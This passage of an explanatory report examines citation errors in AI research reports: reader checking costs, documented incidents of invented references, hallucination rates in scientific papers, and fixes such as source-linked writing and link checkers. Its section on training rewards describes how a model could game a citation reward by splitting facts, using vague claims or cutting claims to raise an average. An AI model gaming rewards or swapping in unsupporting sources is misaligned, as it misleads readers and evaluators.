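Surplus citations add to this, but irrelevant ones add more than redundant ones. Suppose a reader opens a statement's citations in random order and stops at the first page that supports it. If $m$ of its $n$ citations support the statement on their own, and $m$ is at least 1, the average number of pages opened is

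$$\frac{n+1}{m+1}$$

Statement S2 in the Norbridge report cites A and B, which both support it, and C, which doesn't. A reader who opens these sources in random order until one supports the statement opens 4/3 pages on average. Removing C would lower the average to 1. Removing B, a redundant newspaper article, would raise it to 3/2, so citing B saves the reader a little time. The worst case is a statement that none of its citations support, because the reader has to open them all.

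If each of the 90 statements had one good citation and one irrelevant one, and each page took 4 minutes, a reader who opened the citations in random order and stopped at the good one would need an average of 9 hours instead of 6. Real readers may read more than they need to. In a user study reported in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), participants read an average of 2.48 sentences of evidence per claim when 1.88 would have been enough.

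Few people do the full check, even when it is part of their job. The peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) treated citations as a low priority and checked only some of them, mostly those supporting important claims. "I don't have time to review every reference paper," one said.

A spot check is faster. If 19 of the 90 statements don't match their sources, which is about the rate ReportBench found for OpenAI's system, a random sample of ten has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them. Checking the sample takes 40 minutes and will probably show that the report has a problem, but on average it finds only about two of the 19 errors.

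### Trust that the citations haven't earned

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect readers who mostly don't check them. The researchers recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing, which ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences. Every answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got links from a web search for the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

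| Citations shown | Ratings | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

The gains of 0.37 and 0.44 points from including citations are statistically significant but small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment found no significant difference between one citation and five, whereas Search Arena's voters tended to favor answers with more citations.

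According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In the regression, adding citations raised trust by 0.394 points, but making them random subtracted 0.268, leaving a net gain of only 0.126. The published standard errors suggest a margin of error of nearly 0.2 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. That margin is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

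Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10 percent. Trust was lower for the answers they checked. For checked answers with random links, mean trust was 7.55, which doesn't differ significantly from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, so the lower trust among those who checked doesn't show that checking changed anyone's mind. Ding and colleagues found no drop in trust in later answers among participants who had come across a random link, though they had expected one. Seeing a web address is also a much weaker check than reading the page.

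The study relies on one self-reported rating. A person who rates an answer 8 may still not act on it, and Ding and colleagues cite earlier research in which higher trust didn't lead people to rely more on an AI system. Participants also chose their own questions, so some may have already known the answers. It is unknown whether a report with 90 citations has a similar effect on someone making a decision.

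### Three published documents

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published a report in October 2025 on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an analysis of the report's 45 citations. GPTZero classed five as accurate. Another 28 pointed to a real source but had a paraphrased title or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

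GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the report's claims. The table combines its two sets of verdicts.

| Verdict on the reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Probably altered (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated details (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total (33) | 12 | 7 | 14 |

The accuracy of a reference was a poor guide to whether it supported its claim. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with six of the 16 with hallucinated details. Most of the unsupported claims were about AI agents that the source never mentions. In the source for one case study, the "agents" were human employees. Another case study based its description of a Japanese railway's AI agents on a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

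GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but some of the organizations KPMG described also disputed KPMG's claims. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the bank UBS told the *Financial Times* that the report's account of the bank's AI agents was "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways called the claims about it "not accurate", and London's transport authority called those about it "misleading".

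KPMG took the report down. According to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, the firm said it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that it expects staff to validate AI content and verify sources. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already covered the report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it.

Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a government report that contained citation errors. The firm delivered the report, a review of an automated system that Australia's employment department uses to enforce welfare rules, in July 2025. The following month, a newspaper asked about four academic sources that appeared to be wrong. According to Fortune (2025), the corrected version removed references to nonexistent reports and an invented quotation from a federal judge. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were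 unaffected. The department told CFO Dive that the refund was more than A$97,000, or roughly 22 percent of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI tool, MyAssist, to complete and format the citations from a list of sources and drafts. The errors therefore arose after the research was finished, while staff were preparing the report for publication. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some mistakes but missed others. In a later apology, Deloitte admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

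South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment on April 10, 2026. The news site News24 then found fictitious sources in its reference list, ITWeb reported. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10 percent of the academic references were fictitious. The communications minister withdrew the draft on April 26, more than six weeks before the comment period was due to end. The minister told SAnews, the government's news agency, that the most likely explanation was unverified AI-generated citations, and promised consequences for those responsible (*Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

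These cases mainly involve false references rather than over-citation. The Australian and South African documents cited works that don't exist, while KPMG's mostly got the details of real ones wrong and often misreported their contents. The cases are also weak evidence about deep research systems. Deloitte used general AI tools for formatting, and nobody has identified the tool behind the South African references. GPTZero suspects that KPMG used an AI research tool, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

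### Invented references in the scientific literature

Individual scandals can't show how common the problem is. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common it is in scientific papers. The study examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

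The researchers' program searched two large databases of scholarly works for each reference's title and found 95.1 percent. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and corrected titles the program had extracted badly, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. Finally, the program searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

Some references fail such a search for innocent reasons, such as an obscure journal or a formatting fault, and they did so before language models existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore count only the increase over the rate before ChatGPT. In simplified form, the estimate for month $t$ is

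$$H_t = N_t\,(u_t - u_0)$$

where $N_t$ is the number of references, $u_t$ is the share without a match and $u_0$ is the earlier share. The method estimates a total without identifying which individual references are false. These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Share of references that don't exist | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
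| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated the total for 2025 at 146,932, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. The average arXiv paper in the study has about 30 references, so a rate of 0.39 percent means roughly one invented reference for every nine papers.

Most of the increase came from papers with a few false references among many real ones. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more nonexistent references. This links the rise to language models, but the study doesn't identify which tools the writers used.

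Existing checks caught few of the false references. About 79 percent of those submitted to arXiv passed moderation, and 85 percent of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published journal versions. Some false references now have their own Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them, so a reader who looks one up may conclude that the work exists. Language models may also learn them in training.

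False references also distort who gets credit. Real authors named on invented works had published about 69 percent more papers than those named in comparable real references.

Zhao and colleagues regard their total as a lower bound, partly because they checked only titles. They also believe that citing real works for claims those works don't contain is more common and harder to detect. Title checks and link-checking tools both miss this kind of error.

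### Which error does more harm

Suppose Norbridge's council uses the library report to decide whether to keep paying for Sunday opening. The irrelevant guide cited for S2 costs an official about 4 minutes, or $2 at $30 an hour. S6 claims, falsely, that no other library in the county opens on Sundays, and this could persuade the council to keep a service it would otherwise have cut. If that would waste $30,000 and S6 has a 1 percent chance of tipping the vote, its expected cost is

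$$0.01 \times \$30{,}000 = \$300$$

That is as much as 150 irrelevant citations. The figures are invented, but the gap would remain under many other assumptions, because a wrong decision usually does far more harm than a few minutes of wasted reading.

Most unsupported statements won't change any decision. S5, about the corn exchange, is true and has no bearing on the vote, so it does the council no harm. The harm comes from the few statements that are both wrong and important, and a reader can't identify them without checking. A surplus citation wastes a little time for every reader who follows it.

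Surplus citations can also make unsupported statements harder to find. At four minutes a page, an official with 40 minutes can check ten statements if each requires reading one page, but only six or seven if irrelevant links raise the average to 1.5 pages. An irrelevant link does more damage when it is attached to an unsupported statement, because it makes the statement appear to have a source. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that readers trust such statements somewhat more, although the size of the effect for irrelevant links is uncertain.

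### The cost of leaving things out

Citing too little also wastes readers' time. If checking a claim takes 4 minutes with a source at hand and 10 to 15 minutes without one, a missing citation adds 6 to 11 minutes for a reader who wants to check, about as long as it takes to open two or three irrelevant pages. The timings come from different studies that used different claims, so the comparison is approximate.

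Giving readers too little evidence can leave them unable to reach a verdict. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* compared two ways of presenting evidence. Participants successfully verified claims 94 percent of the time when they could work through a ranked list of sentences, and 74 percent when a language model had selected a fixed set for them. The fixed sets often lacked something the reader needed. Reading 0.6 of a sentence too many seems a minor drawback compared with that difference of 20 percentage points.

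The most misleading omission is evidence against a claim. *eTracer* (2026) describes a user study with 30 participants in which only one of three displays pointed out sentences that contradicted a claim, and it attributes readers' recognition of the conflict to those sentences. Rasheed and colleagues propose a score called *contradiction transparency*, which measures what share of the conflicts among the sources the report discloses. If two surveys of Norbridge's library users disagreed and the report cited only one, its score would be zero even if every citation were correct.

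Experts may also find that an AI draft covers too little. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 scientists used an AI assistant to write a report on climate change. The AI's draft of the main sections had 26 references. The scientists roughly doubled its length and ended with 67. They logged about 46.5 hours in the tool, but this included writing as well as checking, so it doesn't measure the time they spent on the missing sources alone.

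Without the cost of the Sunday staff, Norbridge's council could verify all six statements, correct the errors and still make the wrong decision.

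## Ways to reduce both errors

Developers can reduce both errors during note-taking, writing or training, or by correcting the finished text. Acting early can prevent an error while the evidence is still at hand, whereas a later check has to find and fix it. Many of these methods also change how much a report covers.

### Keeping the evidence with the note

*MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant that small groups can run on their own computers, stores each note as a record with fixed fields for the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quotation, the reference and the sub-question it answers. In the Norbridge example, the note on source D would say that most users want Sunday opening to continue, and its value field would be empty. If the writer then produced "72 percent", a simple program could detect that the number matched no recorded value. *EviReport*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, also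 organizes the evidence into small, traceable units before drafting.

Records like these mainly reduce misattribution. They reduce over-citation less, because two records can hold the same fact from different sources. Their effect on coverage depends on what the notes include. MuninAI's screening step tends to keep papers, and it logs a reason for each one it discards, so a user can recover a paper it rejected by mistake.

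Notes can also record what the search failed to find. MuninAI marks each sub-question as open, resolved or unresolvable. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, checks its material before each section and puts a placeholder wherever information is missing. It leaves conflicts for a person to decide, and it doesn't draft a section if something essential is missing and a placeholder can't safely replace it. This removes one of the main reasons systems invent material, which is having to fill a section with nothing to put in it. In the Norbridge report, a line reading "Cost of Sunday staff: not found" would show the council the gap, though it wouldn't widen the report's coverage.

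### Replacing the writer

In some systems, most of the errors that reach the reader come from the last agent in the chain. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced the errors in reports by AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source research system, back to the agents that introduced them. The main agent, which assembles the report, introduced 84.7 percent of them. About 31 percent of its errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting a citation that was in its notes. AI-Q's research agents made mistakes more often (in 71 percent of sampled sentences, against 31 percent for the main agent), but these reach readers only if the main agent uses those sentences. The tracing is approximate, since it agreed with human annotators on 75 percent of the sentences compared.

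ClaimWriter, a writing method published in August 2026, replaces the agent that writes the report. It works in three steps:

1. It extracts facts from the sources.
2. It maps the facts to an outline.
3. It drafts the text from claims that are each linked to a source.

Its developers replaced only the writing component in three research systems. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. At those rates, a report with 20 hallucinated statements would have about 4 to 8, and one with 10 of 20 necessary facts would have 12 to 17.

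The design may explain why both figures improved. S5 and S6, the Norbridge statements about the corn exchange and the county's other libraries, have no source-linked claim to support them, so they would not appear in the draft. If the library's annual report gave the cost of the Sunday staff, that fact would already be listed under a heading. The method still depends on the first step, because misreading a source produces a wrong claim with a link attached. A writer can also combine two sound claims into a conclusion that neither supports. If the first step finds the figure of 400 visitors in both A and B, the draft may well cite both, so over-citation needs a separate remedy.

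Better instructions can help reduce overstatement. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) gives the writer a prompt with rules for keeping conclusions in line with the documents. The rules require the writer to state the conditions under which a result holds, report disagreements between documents and avoid combining separate findings into a stronger one. They would rule out the claim that Sunday opening brought more people into the library, because the attendance figures don't support a conclusion that strong.

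Hirsch and colleagues made two fixes that were almost as simple. They barred uncited information and gave the main agent excerpts from the original pages. These changes improved recall and raised citation precision by 3 to 7 points, so a larger share of the citations helped support their claims.

### Why the rubric scores stayed the same

ClaimWriter was built to fix faults that had left rubric scores stable. Its companion audit, ClaimProbe, exposed these faults by examining individual claims. Such an audit should check whether the report makes claims with no basis in the sources and whether it leaves out facts that the answer needs.

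A rubric judge often can't answer the first question. *RubricAtlas* (2026) has ten general rules for finding flaws in a report's argument, and the first is factual and citation accuracy. But the judge has no web access, so under that rule it can find only errors that are visible in the text or contradict common knowledge. It can detect totals that don't add up or a conclusion that is too confident for the evidence presented, but it can't detect that source D never mentions 72 percent.

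Suppose a rubric for the Norbridge report gives one point for describing what users think of Sunday opening. S3 earns the point with its invented figure. Changing "72 percent" to "most" would remove the error but leave the score unchanged. If the rubric gave the point for "specific figures", the invented version would even score higher.

### Rewards for citing well

Training could change a model's habits without adding a step to every report. The report-writing agents described earlier already point in this direction: *DeepRubric* rewards citations that contain key information, and *To Answer or to Abstain* counts redundant and irrelevant citations as faults. A simple formula, simpler than either system's, shows how such incentives interact:

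$$R = aS - bU - cX$$

Here $S$ is the number of relevant statements supported by their citations, $U$ the number of unsupported statements, and $X$ the number of surplus citations. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive.

Suppose the model thinks a statement has probability $p$ of being supported. Including it adds $pa - (1-p)b$ to the expected reward, so the model gains by including it only if

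$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a = b = 1$, the threshold is 50 percent. Raising the penalty $b$ to 4 raises the threshold to 80 percent. The reports would then contain fewer unsupported statements, but also fewer statements that were probably right, so $b$ in effect determines how much coverage is lost to gain accuracy.

The penalty for surplus citations has a threshold too. If an extra citation raises the chance that the judge accepts the statement by $\Delta$, it pays for itself when

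$$\Delta > \frac{c}{a+b}$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = 0.25$, that is 5 percentage points. If the judge were perfect, a second copy of the same fact would add nothing, so the model would drop it. An unreliable judge might miss the fact in one source but detect it in the other, so the model would learn to keep both. Training against over-citation therefore needs a fairly accurate judge of support.

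The formula is easy to game. A model could split one fact into several statements and receive $a$ for each, or use wording so vague that almost any page supports it ("some users like Sunday opening"). It could also cite a poor website that states a claim plainly instead of a good study that qualifies it. Rewarding each fact that the question requires only once would stop the splitting, but somebody would first have to list those facts.

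Using an average instead of a count creates a different loophole. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, evaluates reports by checking whether the sources cited in a claim's paragraph support it fully, partly or not at all, then averaging over the claims. It also accepts a claim that follows from others in the report, which removes one reason for over-citation because the writer doesn't have to repeat a citation. But if the average were used as a training reward, the writer could raise it by making fewer claims. If partial support earned half a point, the Norbridge report would score 2.5 out of 6, or 42 percent. Cutting everything except S1 and S2 would raise the score to 100 percent.

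Strict formatting rules make some of these errors easier to catch. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, requires the agent to open only pages that its own searches returned, cite evidence only from pages it successfully opened, and mark the exact words that each citation supports. An agent that follows these rules can't cite an invented address, and a checker can see which text each citation covers.

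### Letting the model check its links

The simplest way to repair a finished report is to test its links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* introduces urlhealth, an 83-line program that requests a web address and classifies the link as live, dead but archived in the Wayback Machine, probably hallucinated, or unknown. Three models answered 435 expert questions and could use urlhealth to test and replace their links over several rounds.

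| Model | Broken before | Broken after | Live after | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 78.0% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 88.9% | about 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 79.3% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but "under 1 percent" counts only confirmed failures. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the unknown links in a real browser and found that 11 percent were neither live nor blocked. If that rate applies to each model, between 1 and 3 percent of all links were still bad. The paper also reports a hallucination rate of 1.8 percent for GPT-5.1 after correction, three times the model's rate for all broken links, so one figure must be wrong or use a different definition.

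Some of the bad links may have disappeared because the models cited less. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question in the main study and 11.1 in the second test. The second test used a fifth of the questions and a different procedure, so the drop can't be attributed to the tool alone.

A weaker model, gpt-5-nano, called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 48 hallucinated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5 percent of links were still broken. A program outside the model could block flagged links from being published.

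Even if every link in a report works, the linked pages may not support its claims. When a check flags a dead link, the model can replace it with any working page on the same topic, which turns a fabricated reference into a misattribution. This may leave readers worse off, because they could have found the dead link by clicking it.

### Deleting and rewriting statements

*Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (2023) describes an early method that rewrites sentences the source doesn't support and removes those for which the source offers too little to base a rewrite on. With this method, S3 would become "most users want Sunday opening to continue", and S6 would be removed.

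How much content this removes depends on which statements the rule covers. The estimates in the table below use the counts that Chen and colleagues published for first drafts. The second column shows the result of removing only cited claims that the cited pages don't support, and the third shows the result of also removing every uncited claim.

| System | Claims lost, cited failures only | Claims lost, uncited claims too |
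|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini version) | 14% | 68% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 19% | 37% |
| LangChain | 14% | 56% |
| DR Tulu | 24% | 49% |

A rule that deletes every claim without a supporting citation would remove between a third and two-thirds of a typical report, much of it true. Rewriting would save some of these claims, so that range is closer to a worst case. ReportBench's judges accepted 96 percent of the uncited statements in reports by OpenAI's system. Deleting them all would therefore remove about 23 true statements for each false one.

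An inaccurate judge increases the loss of sound claims. In *DEER*'s test of its judge on 87 claims, deleting every claim the judge rejected would have removed at least 15 sound claims and at most five bad ones. That would be a bad trade-off for most reports, although it might be acceptable in a medical leaflet.

Rewriting keeps more of the content, provided that the model edits one sentence at a time with access to the source. A general request to improve the report can do far more harm than good. Perplexity's system, for example, dropped all the citations from most of its revised reports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* grades repairs on a five-step scale from "none" to "replace", which at least encourages the smallest change that works, often a single word.

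### Pruning citations

Pruning surplus citations is the safest edit when the judge correctly identifies them, because it removes no content. In S2, a pruner would first delete C, the irrelevant guide, and then B, the newspaper article, unless the newspaper had made its own count.

A program that removes redundant citations has to delete them one at a time and test the remaining set again after each deletion. For example, a report might claim that Sundays are busier than Saturdays, citing A and B for the Sunday figure and E for the Saturday figure. If the program tested each citation once and then deleted every redundant one, it would remove both A and B, since each is redundant while the other remains, and leave the Sunday figure without a source.

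If the judge wrongly classifies C as sufficient support for the figure of 400 visitors, A and B may be deleted, leaving only C, which does not support it. It is therefore safer to remove irrelevant citations first and to drop a redundant one only after a second check of the source that would remain.

### When the checker is wrong

Reference checkers also make mistakes, and some make many. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several on two sets of references. The generated set had 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 that the researchers had altered or invented. The real-world set had 2,889 genuine references and 467 false ones from scholarly writing. A reference counted as false if the work didn't exist or a key detail, such as the author or venue, was wrong.

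| Checker | Genuine references flagged, generated set | Genuine references flagged, real-world set | False references caught, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 78% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 47% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% | 75% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 4% | 5% | 95% |

Two of the four commercial checkers, GPT-5.2 and GPTZero, rejected nearly half of the genuine references in the real-world set. The other two did better on that set, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected almost everything in the generated set. The language models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

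Shi and colleagues take the two sets of results as evidence that their generated references behave like real ones. Their statistical test covers only GPTZero's verdicts on false references, where the rates do match. On genuine references, GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled, and GPT-5.2 went from a perfect record to the worst. Except for Gemini's, the commercial checkers' results in the second column would be hard to predict from the first. The researchers also found that models told to search through their web interfaces didn't reliably do so, which may explain some of the erratic results.

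Even a 5 percent false alarm rate is a problem when false references are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39 percent of the references in new arXiv papers don't exist. Among 10,000 such references, CiteAudit's system would catch about 37 of the 39 invented ones and flag about 514 genuine ones, or 14 false alarms for each invented one caught. Its real precision would be somewhat better, because it also looks for wrong details in references to real works, and such errors are more common.

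Some false alarms come from errors in extracting references, before any model checks them. According to *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), programs that read references from PDF files can drop a space and break an identifier, which then looks invented. They can also misread a fragment of a table as a reference, and nobody can find the work it appears to cite.

More specific verdicts reduce the harm from mistakes. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) separates exact references from those with minor errors, such as a wrong year, and those with major errors, where no matching work exists. Its program finds the closest real publication, has a language model compare it with the reference, and sends suspicious matches, such as a working identifier attached to the wrong title, to a second model. The program's verdict was right for 88.9 percent of the test references,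 though these were physics citations with errors deliberately introduced using a language model. With three verdicts, a wrong year leads to a correction rather than an accusation of fabrication. Like CiteAudit, the program doesn't check whether the work supports the sentence that cites it.

Human reviewers can also be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave specialists with PhD-level training claims whose correct verdicts were already known. Without assistance, the specialists were right only 60.8 percent of the time. A flag from a checker is therefore a reason to open the source, not to delete the claim automatically.

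### What to check first

In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, the librarian Aaron Tay considers the problem of invented references largely solved in academic research tools, but finds that faithfulness to the sources remains hard. Error rates for general tools also suggest that faithfulness is the bigger problem, so a reader with 40 minutes should spend most of them reading cited passages. Each statement takes about four minutes to check, so 40 minutes is enough for ten.

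1. **Look for what is missing.** Before opening any links, list the facts that the decision requires and see whether the report has them. This takes a minute or two, and no citation check can reveal an omission such as the cost of the Sunday staff.
2. **Check the statements that could change the decision.** Pick about five. For each one with a citation, find the passage and compare the number, the group it describes and any qualifications. Don't stop at a working link or a page on the right topic: only 39 to 77 percent of citations from the major companies' models passed Onweller and colleagues' check of the facts. Once one source supports the statement, skip the others unless the point is disputed.
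3. **Search for evidence on important statements without a citation.** Claims that something doesn't exist deserve particular suspicion, as do conclusions that join several sources. The rest can wait, since ReportBench's judges accepted between 82 and 99 percent of uncited statements.
4. **Use the remaining time on a random sample.** If 19 of 90 cited statements don't match their sources, five chosen at random have a 70 percent chance of including at least one. Finding one is a good reason to check more before relying on the report.
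5. **Look up every reference before publishing or reusing the list.** Someone who only wants an answer can skip this step. For an organization that puts its name on the report, a few invented references can be enough to force a withdrawal, and searching for a title takes much less time than reading the work.
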